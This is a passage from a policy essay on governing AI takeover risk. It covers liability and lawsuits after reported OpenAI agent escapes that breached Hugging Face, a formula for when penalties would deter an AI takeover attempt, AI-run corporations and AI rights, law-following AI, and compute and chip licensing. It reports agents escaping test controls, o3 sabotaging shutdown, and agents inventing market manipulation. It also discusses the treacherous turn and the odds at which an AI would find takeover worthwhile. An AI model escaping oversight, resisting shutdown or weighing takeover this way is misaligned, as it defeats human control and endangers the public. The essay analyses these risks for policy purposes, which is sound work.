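Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million. If the same project has a 1% chance of causing a small accident that leads to a lawsuit, the punitive damages would need to be:

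$10 million ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion

If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, the damages would be $100 billion, which could bankrupt the developer. Experts disagree about the risk by more than this, so a court would have little basis for choosing a figure. American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be acceptable, although judges may consider the harm that could have happened. Even so, Weil's proposal has an important advantage over ordinary damages because it gives developers a reason to prevent small accidents that warn of larger ones.

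### What followed the Hugging Face breach

The breach by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was this kind of accident. Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Compensation for the direct damage might therefore be modest, but OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot".

The table counts days from 13 July, when the agents' recorded activity ended.

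| Date in 2026 | Event | Days later |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 3 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were involved | 8 |
| 24 August | Alabama announces a subpoena to OpenAI | 42 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a detailed account | 44 |
| 29 September | An advocacy group sues OpenAI | 78 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 126 |

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes that, by OpenAI's account, the company realised it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. A victim with less skilled security staff might have taken much longer to notice the attack.

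In August, Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding more information from OpenAI, according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed the coalition's letter with a subpoena, and California issued its own in October. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies.

These inquiries produced information that the public didn't have. OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly reported only 27 incidents by the time the state sued. If outsiders could sue only over incidents they knew about, they could have acted on at most:

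27 ÷ 80 ≈ 34%

The figure is only a rough guide to the chance of liability, because an agent can escape its controls without harming anyone outside the company. But it shows why duties to report incidents matter to liability. If only a third of harmful incidents were discovered, damages would have to be three times the harm to give a company the right incentive.

Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in California on 29 September. LASST says that responding to the breach diverted its work and resources, and accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of breaking the state's computer access laws. It alleges that people at OpenAI caused the access with "actual knowledge or in willful blindness". AB 316 would stop OpenAI from blaming its agents, but LASST would still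 have to prove what those people knew. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

California also relies on unfair competition law and calls OpenAI's testing a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms or endangers a community. The state claims the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

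The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, and the total depends on what counts as a violation. If a court counted 80 incidents once each against the two named defendants, the penalty would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If it instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 agent actions that Hugging Face reconstructed, the total would be $88 million. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI companies in California attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. Even $88 million would be less than 0.05% of that half.

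California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports. This sum could be much larger, but it may be hard to calculate because testing an unreleased model doesn't earn money directly. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the state's claims.

The most powerful remedy in both cases is an injunction, a court order that would restrict OpenAI's future conduct. Shavell describes injunctions obtained by private plaintiffs as privately initiated regulation. Florida has gone further than either California or LASST. Its attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June (Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026)), and in September asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. Such an order would be tighter than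 any restriction American licensing rules now impose, but it would apply to only one company.

Other lawsuits concern harm to ChatGPT's users or to people those users attacked. At least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT by November. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) adds that British Columbia has sued over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT.

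Before any court ordered it to, OpenAI said it was isolating its tests better and monitoring its agents more closely. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed to these changes, but so may bad publicity and the company's own alarm. The changes didn't prevent another escape on 20 September. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected that agent within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. A fine can't stop a run that is already under way, however large or certain the fine is.

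### Where each tool works better

Liability works better than licensing for acts that are common, usually harmless and hard to define in advance. Nobody could sensibly license every computer program, conversation or paid errand. A developer also knows more than an official about how its models behave. OpenAI said its agents had found a previously unknown vulnerability, which an inspector could hardly have anticipated.

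But an inspector could have asked whether OpenAI would notice an escape, or whether an alarm would stop a run automatically, without knowing about that vulnerability. Prior approval is most useful for precautions like these, because officials can check them before a test and they may be worthless if a company adds them only after a disaster.

The case for prior checks becomes much stronger when the possible harm exceeds any company's assets. A developer worth $1 trillion has the same amount to lose whether its system causes $1 trillion of damage or $100 trillion. After a successful takeover, the developer would almost certainly escape liability, because courts could no longer enforce a judgment. Its managers would be victims too, which gives them a reason to be careful regardless of the law. That reason may not be enough if they underestimate the danger or believe that a rival will take the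 same risk anyway.

Governments can use both licences and later penalties. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that combining regulation with liability is generally better than using either alone, because regulators don't know enough about every risk and companies may escape being sued or be unable to pay. Road traffic law combines them: a driver who obeys the speed limit can still owe damages for carelessly hitting a cyclist. A developer could likewise need approval for its containment and alarms before testing a dangerous model, and still have to pay damages if its agents broke into someone else's servers.

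## Whether penalties can deter an AI system itself

A fine gives a company's managers a reason to be careful. It affects the company's AI systems only if the managers then change how the systems work or what they are allowed to do. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law should also be able to penalise AI systems directly. Whether such penalties would deter a system from attempting a takeover depends on what it could lose and how likely the attempt is to succeed.

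### Where human liability runs out

Arbel and colleagues imagine a law under which victims could sue Walmart if an employee went on a killing spree, but nobody could punish the employee. Walmart can choose and supervise its staff, but only the employee knows what he is planning, and he can prevent the crime by not committing it. AI agents raise the same problem, because checking every decision would cost more than delegating the work saves. The article cites an experiment in which AI trading agents developed, without being asked, a scheme to push up a share price and then sell.

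Human liability still reaches further than this comparison suggests. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that courts ask whether a type of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have predicted exactly how it happened. A company that deploys a kind of agent known to exceed its instructions can't defend itself by saying it didn't predict what the agent would do.

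Sometimes an AI agent has no principal left to sue. Qu and colleagues describe agents that would earn enough to pay for their own computers and keep running after their operator lost interest or disappeared. They accept that no fully self-sustaining agent existed when they wrote in April 2026, but they don't think legal risk will stop people from launching one, because it deters only those who try to comply. Someone acting out of ideology, malice or curiosity may ignore that risk, particularly if launching an agent is cheap and anonymous.

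Their evidence is that people have already launched partly independent agents, such as Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet. Nothing suggests that launching it was illegal, so it doesn't show that people will defy a ban. Even a ban that stopped only law-abiding companies would reduce the number of such agents, though one determined person could still launch one.

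### Thin and thick identity

Before the law can penalise an AI system, someone has to identify the system that acted. In an example that Arbel and colleagues set in 2030, a man lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI comes to his home because one of these systems used a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

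Thin identity ties an AI system's act to a human principal, so that a court can ask whether that person was at fault. Thick identity distinguishes AI agents by their goals, so that a penalty affects the agent that misbehaved.

The article illustrates the second problem with the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever Betty does something wrong, the authorities punish Anna. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, this won't deter her. If the twins care only that one of them gets what they want, Anna may confess to protect Betty, and the authorities would have to punish both.

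Two copies of an AI model might share every goal, or one might have instructions to book a flight to Istanbul while the other is booking one to Copenhagen. Models from different companies can also work towards the same goal. Nobody can yet tell from a model's weights whether two agents share goals, and some agents exist for only a few minutes.

### A company that could lose its computers

Arbel and colleagues propose an AI-run company, which they call an "A-corp", to solve both problems. It would own property, make contracts and answer lawsuits in its own name. Its human owners would be publicly known and would normally risk only what they had invested. Courts could make them pay more if, for example, they had left the company without enough money to cover likely claims.

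An AI manager would control the A-corp with a digital key. It could give other AI systems narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100 or reading network settings without changing them. The law would treat anything a system did under these permissions as the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp couldn't blame a subordinate.

The A-corp would also own the computing power that its AI systems use. If a court took some of this away, the systems would be less able to achieve their goals, whatever those goals were. They would therefore have a reason to avoid causing harm even if they put no value on obeying the law.

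Thick identity is supposed to emerge from how A-corps manage their property. A manager that gave full control to a system with different goals could lose everything and have no legal way to get it back, so it would share control only with systems it trusted. The Istanbul agent might let the Copenhagen agent look up taxis to the airport but not pay for flights. Some managers would misjudge whom to trust, and their A-corps would waste money, run out of computing power and close. The surviving A-corps would pursue consistent goals, and courts could penalise them without knowing how many AI systems were inside.

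This prediction is based on how ordinary companies behave, and these companies can survive for years with managers who disagree or steal from them. Competition also rewards profit, which may come from breaking the law if the authorities rarely notice.

Another weakness is that the A-corp's assets ultimately belong to its human owners, so confiscating them matters to an AI system only if it could have used them for its own goals. The article acknowledges that an owner might prefer to take the money out and close the company, and suggests that owners might instead pay useful AI systems a kind of salary by letting them use some of the assets as they choose.

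Arbel and colleagues expect some businesses to insist on dealing with A-corps so that they have someone to sue. But a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check who is driving beforehand, and a seller of illegal goods may prefer not to know who is buying. They therefore want the law eventually to require AI agents to act in public only through a registered A-corp, and to require businesses to check the agents' credentials. Penalizing an AI system would then depend on someone having checked its identity beforehand.

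### When a penalty deters a takeover

Since the courts might not survive a successful takeover, a penalty counts only if the attempt fails. Let w be the chance of success, V the value of success to the AI system, p the chance of a penalty after a failed attempt, and s what the system would lose. The penalty deters the attempt if:

(1 − w) × p × s > w × V

Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 1,000 to the system, it has assets worth 100 to lose, and a failed attempt has a 50% chance of being punished. With a 1% chance of success, the expected penalty is:

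0.99 × 0.5 × 100 = 49.5

The expected gain is only 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the penalty deters the system. If the chance of success rises to 10%, the expected gain is 100 and the expected penalty falls to 45, so the system makes the attempt.

| Chance of success | Expected gain | Expected penalty | Deterred? | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 49.5 | Yes | More than 20 |
| 5% | 50 | 47.5 | No | More than 105 |
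| 10% | 100 | 45 | No | More than 222 |
| 50% | 500 | 25 | No | More than 2,000 |
| 90% | 900 | 5 | No | More than 18,000 |

Deterrence fails once a takeover attempt has more than about a 4.8% chance of success. As that chance rises, the system becomes more likely to gain from trying and less likely to be penalized, so the loss needed to deter it grows very quickly. But the system can't lose more than it has, just as a judgment-proof company can't pay a fine larger than its assets.

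Deterrence depends on how likely the system thinks it is to succeed. If it overestimates its chances, it may attempt a takeover that is almost certain to fail.

Fraud and theft are easier to deter than a takeover because the courts still function after the crime succeeds. An A-corp that cheats its customers can keep the money for a year and then lose it in a lawsuit.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

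A misaligned AI system, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, may have almost nothing to lose. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that the law treats AI systems as their owners' property. If a system's goals overlapped 40% with its owner's, the company would gladly replace it with one whose goals overlapped 80%. A system that expects to be switched off anyway has little reason to fear punishment.

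In the example above, suppose the system thinks it has a 90% chance of being shut down however well it behaves. Its assets are then worth only 10 to it, and the expected penalty at a 1% chance of success is:

0.99 × 0.5 × 10 ≈ 5

This is less than the expected gain of 10, so even a 1% chance is worth taking.

Salib and Goldstein, who are also two of the three people behind the A-corp proposal, treat the relationship as a game between humanity and AI. Each side can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or leave it alone. Their illustrative payoffs are:

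| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A right not to be deleted can prevent conflict in the model, but the result is fragile. In one version, the right leaves an exploited but obedient AI system with 1,500 and humans with 3,500. The AI system prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from conflict, and humans prefer it to leaving AI alone. But if attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to keep the AI system from attacking. This would leave them with at most 2,999, so they would do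 better to leave AI alone, and the AI system would then do better to attack.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because nobody would be left to sue whoever broke it. But they could make smaller bargains that benefit both sides. For example, humans could give an AI computing power in exchange for a cancer treatment. Many such bargains could make continued peace worth more to both sides than victory.

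With the payoffs in the table, trade would have to add more than 2,000 to each side's 3,000 before keeping the peace was better than attacking a peaceful opponent. If trade changed only the peaceful outcome, each side would still do better to attack if it expected the other to attack. Trade therefore makes peace possible, but both sides also have to trust that it will last.

The proposal also requires people to have something to sell to AI systems. Salib and Goldstein argue that people might still have something to sell even if AI systems became better at every job, for the same reason that a surgeon who types quickly may still hire a typist. But they exclude systems strong enough to overpower humanity reliably, which may need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them.

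These rights would also make takeover easier for an AI system that had no intention of keeping the peace, because it could openly own servers and hold money in its own name.

### Do AI systems respond to penalties?

Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI system doesn't need feelings, such as fear of prison or regret at losing money, for penalties to deter it. Even bacteria swim towards nutrients and away from toxins. A penalty can work if it makes the system's goal harder to achieve and the system finds out about it in time.

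Some agents may not meet this condition. An agent whose only goal is to finish a task within the hour loses nothing if a court confiscates its computers next year. Punishment would have to fall on a longer-lasting system that cared about the loss, which is why thick identity matters.

Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation for sceptics in which language models respond to changing legal incentives. The article reports no figures from the simulation, and a model may choose differently there than it would with real money or computers.

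In 2025 tests by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of the model itself. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told they would never run again.

These tests didn't offer the models a choice between obeying a law and incurring a penalty, and o3 is now an old model. But they do suggest that threatening a system with shutdown as a punishment may lead it to evade shutdown instead of behaving better. A more useful experiment would vary the chance of success, the chance of detection and the size of the loss separately, to test whether current models change their behaviour near the point the formula predicts.

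### Copies and slow courts

Copying can make a penalty much smaller. Suppose ten copies share a goal and divide the assets worth 100 equally. If one copy tries to take over and fails, and a court can identify only that copy, the court can take only 10. The penalty then fails to deter an attempt with even a 1% chance of success, just as it failed to deter the system that expected to be shut down.

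Arbel and colleagues answer that copies in the same A-corp would share its assets and lose them together. A copy outside it would need its own computing power to act, and they expect sellers to prefer customers they can sue. That preference would help most if nearly all sellers checked credentials, which many don't today. A system could also spread its copies across several A-corps, and the authorities would have to recognise that the copies were working together.

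According to Qu and colleagues, a population of agents persists when it starts new copies faster than the authorities shut down old ones. If the authorities shut down 20 copies a week and the population started 25, each shutdown would be a loss to that copy but wouldn't stop the others.

Blycha and colleagues object that courts answer questions slowly and after the event, while agents act at machine speed. An A-corp partly solves this, because it would still exist when a case reached court even if the agents involved had vanished. But a judgment a year later can't interrupt an attack. Blycha and colleagues want software to check an agent's legal authority at the moment it acts, which would block unauthorized actions rather than penalize them.

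### The treacherous turn

An AI system might behave well while it is weak and attack once it is strong enough to win, which AI safety researchers call a treacherous turn. Under the formula, a penalty can deter a system with a 1% chance of success but not one with the same goals and a 10% chance, so years of good behaviour may be poor evidence of how a system will act once it is stronger.

Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that A-corps would make this worse by giving AI systems resources. They reply that the systems would want resources anyway, and that courts can monitor and confiscate what an A-corp owns. A system that can prosper legally also has less to gain from rebelling. Other A-corps that benefit from trade would have a reason to stop a rebel. The tools A-corps develop to monitor their own AI staff could also help people monitor A-corps.

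Greater wealth does raise the stakes. If the system in the example had assets worth 1,000 to lose instead of 100, the penalty would deter it up to a chance of success of:

(0.5 × 1,000) ÷ (0.5 × 1,000 + 1,000) ≈ 33%

But if the same wealth raised its chance of success from 1% to 40%, the law could no longer deter a system that it could have deterred without the A-corp. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. The hope that other A-corps would intervene also assumes that they wouldn't join in, but in *AI 2027* the American and Chinese AI systems make a deal with each other.

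Arbel and colleagues promise an answer to the problem of a single catastrophic act, but their replies to objections don't include one. Penalties are weakest in that case, since there may be no second offence to prevent.

### Obeying the law whatever the penalty

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to obey human laws. An earlier forum post, *Law-Following AI 1*, describes a system that acts as if the law bound it just as it would a human, whether or not its principal wants it to. If the design worked, the system would refuse to attempt an illegal takeover even with a 90% chance of success, odds at which no realistic penalty would be a deterrent.

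Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, says the proposal's main legal innovation is giving AI agents duties without making them legal persons. Salib and Goldstein take almost the opposite approach, regarding property and contract rights as a precondition for imposing duties on AI systems.

Customers with a lot to lose if an agent breaks the law may be the most likely to demand law-following AI. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want governments to verify that AI agents will refuse illegal orders before giving the agents official powers. This would also protect the public from an official who wanted to use AI to break the law.

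It is hard to build such a system and to know that it works. Arbel and colleagues compare AI training to scolding a puppy for urinating in the living room, after which it may decide that the bedroom is allowed. A model penalised in tests for breaking the law might similarly learn to obey it only in situations that resemble tests. Users can also alter models whose weights are public, and have already released a version of one OpenAI model with most of its safeguards removed. O'Keefe and colleagues call their account only a first step.

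Perfect obedience to the law would not rule out every takeover scenario. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems can gain control legally, so a law-following system would have no reason to refrain.

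## Choosing where a new check would do most

Suppose a legislature wanted to make an AI takeover harder and had the votes for only one new check. Researchers and politicians have proposed at least five: identifying cloud companies' largest customers, tracking AI chips, giving AI agents identifiers, identifying the clients of marketplaces where software hires people, and licensing the developers of frontier models. To choose, the legislature would need to know how many routes to a takeover each check covers, which routes it leaves open, how quickly its threshold goes out of date, and how much it burdens people who are doing nothing wrong.

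### Identifying large computing customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud companies identify any customer who uses about as much computing power as it took to train GPT-4. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and beneficial owners, and a general description of the project. It would report suspicious cases, such as a customer whose source of money couldn't be determined, to a new unit in the US Commerce Department. Cloud companies already count chip-hours for billing, so they could see a customer approaching the threshold without looking at its data.

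A footnote considers an AI system that spreads like a computer worm and tries to obtain more computing power. Egan and Heim want providers to make sure that whoever uses the chips is a legitimate legal entity. But their threshold is for training, and they leave the running of finished models to later work. By common estimates, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. A server with eight H100s, working at 40% of its maximum speed, performs about 3.2 × 10^15 operations a second, so it would take:

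2 × 10^25 ÷ (3.2 × 10^15) ≈ 6.3 × 10^9 seconds, or about 200 years

An AI system that rented one server to run a copy of itself would never come near the threshold.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers check that customers have any licence the law requires, cut off those that don't, and disable any AI system that behaves like a computer worm. It would also count a developer that uses its own data centre as a customer, which would close a large gap.

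No country has adopted either scheme in full. The 2024 American proposal covered only foreign customers and apparently never became final, while the November 2026 rule concerns customers tied to restricted countries. Egan and Heim expected a federal register of company owners to help providers identify who owns shell companies, but the Treasury has since exempted American companies from it.

### Tracking chips

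A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines a global registry with records of every sale, identity checks on buyers and location checks after the sale. Chipmakers would supply much of the information, and governments would have to agree on who kept it.

No such global registry exists, but parts of one are appearing. The Chip Security Act, still before Congress in early December, would require location checks and make chipmakers tell the government if they suspected that a prohibited user had their processors (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

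Tracking a chip's location doesn't disable it. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, plans a stricter bill next year. Anyone operating advanced processors would need a licence, and each chip would have to verify that licence before connecting. If the rule applied inside the United States, it would cover companies that bought their servers domestically, which export controls don't do. It would also be harder to ignore than a paper licence because the hardware would check it.

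### Identifiers for AI agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with an instance could look up its record to find out whom to contact if it malfunctioned. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and other colleagues, 2025) adds ways to tie an agent's actions to its user or another responsible person. The A-corp's digital certificates would do a similar job. Companies that deploy agents would probably issue the identifiers, and a public or private registry would store them.

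Congress has only begun to consider the idea. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of Congress announced in September. The bill calls for guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology on tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. The guidelines would help a company track its own agents, but they wouldn't require anyone to turn away an agent without an identifier.

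Number plates work because a police officer notices a car without one, but an AI agent without an identifier can look like a person using a browser. A website could spot such an agent only by asking visitors to prove they are human.

### Identity checks on marketplaces that hire people

A marketplace such as RentAHuman could verify each client's identity before publishing a task. British and European platforms already identify their workers for tax purposes, but no general law in the United States, Britain or the EU requires platforms to verify their clients.

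The check would give a worker someone to sue and make it easier to detect that one client had posted twenty related errands. The site would have to check every client, including people hiring for small household jobs, because software can also post through the ordinary website. An AI system could still work through a genuine company, advertise elsewhere or persuade someone to help for free.

### Licensing developers

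In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency that could grant and revoke licences for "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*.

An unsigned proposal, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, would require three licences: one to bring together more than about 1,000 advanced chips, one to train a powerful model, and one to release it. Anyone can upload a finished model anonymously, so officials need to know about it while the developer is training it. They can't if the developer trains it on chips they don't know about. The proposal would put a single agency in charge of all three licences.

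The Institute for Law & AI concluded, in short, that the US government could not create this system under existing law, in its memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*.

A new law would have its own difficulties. Besides any First Amendment challenge, the government would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025). Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that the approval system for medicines would transfer easily to AI, partly because the product is hard to define. A drug company seeks approval for one molecule, but a developer's model may change every few weeks.

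Congress has several bills to choose from:

- The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence and require federal approval before a company deployed an advanced system. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives it long odds.
- The FRONTIER Act would require plans for severe risks, incident reports and outside reviews, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. WLRN adds that the government would license the reviewers, and that the commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".
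- The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers keep a way to shut their systems down.

None of them had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act would license the auditor rather than the developer, so it is closer to a provider licence than to what Altman requested.

### Comparing the five

The second column refers to the five scenarios compared earlier.

| Check | Where it could matter | Main routes left open | How fast the threshold ages | Cost to lawful users |
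|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying large computing customers | Karnofsky's; in three others the customers are genuine | Small rentals, theft, genuine companies' accounts | Fast | Low, because few customers qualify |
| Tracking chips | The same | Chips in approved places | Fast, especially if it counts chips | Mostly falls on chipmakers |
| Agent identifiers | Karnofsky's and the mail-order story | Agents that pass as people | No threshold | High if everyone must prove they are human |
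| Marketplace identity checks | Karnofsky's and the mail-order story | Persuasion, ordinary job advertisements | No threshold | An identity check for every small errand |
| Developer licences | All five, if they cover training and internal use | Foreign, stolen and already published models; mistaken approvals | Fast | High for a few companies |

A developer licence would cover the most scenarios, because every one begins with somebody training a model. An AI system might evade a check on renting computers by stealing one. A licence only for releasing models would miss the scenario in *AI 2027*, where the decisive work happens inside the company. Even a licence for internal use might fail there, since government representatives sit on the committee that keeps Agent-4 in use. In the gradual scenarios, officials might never see a model dangerous enough for them to refuse a licence.

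On its own, identifying large computing customers does much less than a training licence would, but it is cheap, and officials would need it to enforce a licence anyway. That makes it the better place to start if Congress won't pass one.

### How a threshold ages

Three of the five checks depend on a quantity of computing power, and developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less. Take a task that needs 760 H100s today, roughly the limit in the November 2026 rule. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then in two years it will need:

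760 ÷ 3² ≈ 84 chips

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the task will need:

760 ÷ 6² ≈ 21 chips

The slowest rate in the table is for image recognition. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, a 2023 article by Narayanan and Kapoor, notes that training a classifier of the same quality became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, a factor of about 1.7 per year.

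| Yearly improvement | Chips needed after one year | After two years | Time until one eight-chip server is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 443 | 258 | 8.4 years |
| 3-fold | 253 | 84 | 4.1 years |
| 6-fold | 127 | 21 | 2.5 years |

These rates are very uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly reduction of about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Progress may also come in jumps, and the cost of running a model can fall at a different rate from the cost of training one.

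A threshold set as a number of chips becomes outdated even faster because the chips improve too. A thousand B200s have about 2.3 times the total processing performance of a thousand H100s.

Regulators can lower a threshold, but then it affects more people. To keep covering the task in the example, the limit of 12 million TPP would have to fall to about 1.3 million after two years at the threefold rate, or 330,000 at the sixfold rate. Three eight-chip servers would exceed the lower limit, and an ordinary company might rent that many for a few weeks. A check that began with a handful of AI developers would then apply to thousands of businesses.

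Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the threshold whenever a model matches an earlier one's test results using less computing power. The European Commission can already change the AI Act's threshold without new legislation. Egan and Heim point out that a threshold could also rise if society became better at handling the risks.

### Can anyone enforce a licence?

Narayanan and Kapoor object that malicious developers would simply train models without a licence. Governments could watch data centres for large training runs, but as costs fell they would have to watch ever smaller ones, with more intrusive surveillance and unprecedented international cooperation. Their example is Falcon, one of the most capable open models of the time, which took 384 chips and 60 days to train:

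384 × 60 × 24 = 552,960 chip-hours

At their quoted prices of $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, that comes to $0.8 million to $2.3 million. Their cost estimate of less than $1 million fits only the lower prices, though they note that large customers usually pay less.

They conclude that licensing would gain a few years at most, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today and the law requires a licence above 1,000. Someone could train the model without a licence once efficiency improved a hundredfold, which would take about 4.2 years if efficiency triples each year and 2.6 years if it increases sixfold each year.

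Those who would license hardware, training and release together accept that some developers would get through. They compare their system to nuclear non-proliferation, which has been imperfect but useful. If each of the three checks independently missed half of the violations, only one in eight would escape all of them:

0.5³ = 12.5%

The checks may not be independent, though, because a developer with undeclared chips could avoid the first two together.

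A few years could still matter a lot if developers used them to make models safer. The licence would also apply first to the companies building the most capable models, and these companies can't easily hide because they have offices, shareholders and large data centres. But governments would have to punish violations. Egan and Heim write that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports.

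### Market concentration

A licence might protect the companies that already have one. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a handful of developers would decide what their models may say and would influence opinion on a massive scale. Thousands of apps built on the same model would share its security flaws. Licensed companies would also gain political power, and could dismiss their critics as outsiders who didn't understand the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have a diverse group of academics, companies and non-profits develop and evaluate the most advanced models.

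Advocates reply that only a few wealthy companies work at the frontier anyway. Heim and colleagues expect their scheme to have little effect on competition because it would apply to workloads costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the unsigned proposal, developers would compete to find better ways to make models safe if the rules let them choose the method.

Licensing could fail to stop lawbreakers and still crush competition if small, honest companies gave up. The concentration problem also gets worse as the threshold is lowered over time, because each reduction brings in smaller firms that find compliance harder to afford. Having fewer models could also make Christiano's scenario more dangerous, because the systems society depends on would be more likely to fail together.

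### Privacy and anonymity

People have good reasons to use computers without giving their names. A journalist may be protecting a source, and a dissident may be hiding from a government that would want to see a cloud company's customer list.

Egan and Heim answer that their threshold would affect only a small number of customers, who already give the same information to their banks. However, providers couldn't easily verify what those customers were doing without inspecting private data, and some sell services designed to make inspection impossible. Heim and colleagues think providers could distinguish training from ordinary use from technical records they already have. But learning what data a model was trained on would require access to the customer's code and data, or new techniques that let customers prove such facts without revealing secrets.

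Agent identifiers and marketplace checks work only if they include small users, which means checking nearly everyone. Banking gives some idea of what that would cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance in 2022.

### Moving to other countries

A developer that dislikes one country's rules can rent computers in another. Egan and Heim accept that if the United States acted alone, customers who valued privacy might leave American providers. Heim and colleagues say their scheme's success depends on many countries adopting it.

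The best reply from advocates is that only a few suppliers sell the chips, so the United States can make safety rules a condition of buying them. It already uses this power against smuggling. According to The Vanguard USA, the November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts some American companies. The Commerce Department also said it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

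That threat is most effective against large training clusters, which take years to build and need a steady supply of new chips. It is much weaker against someone who needs 21 chips, because a country may already have that many.
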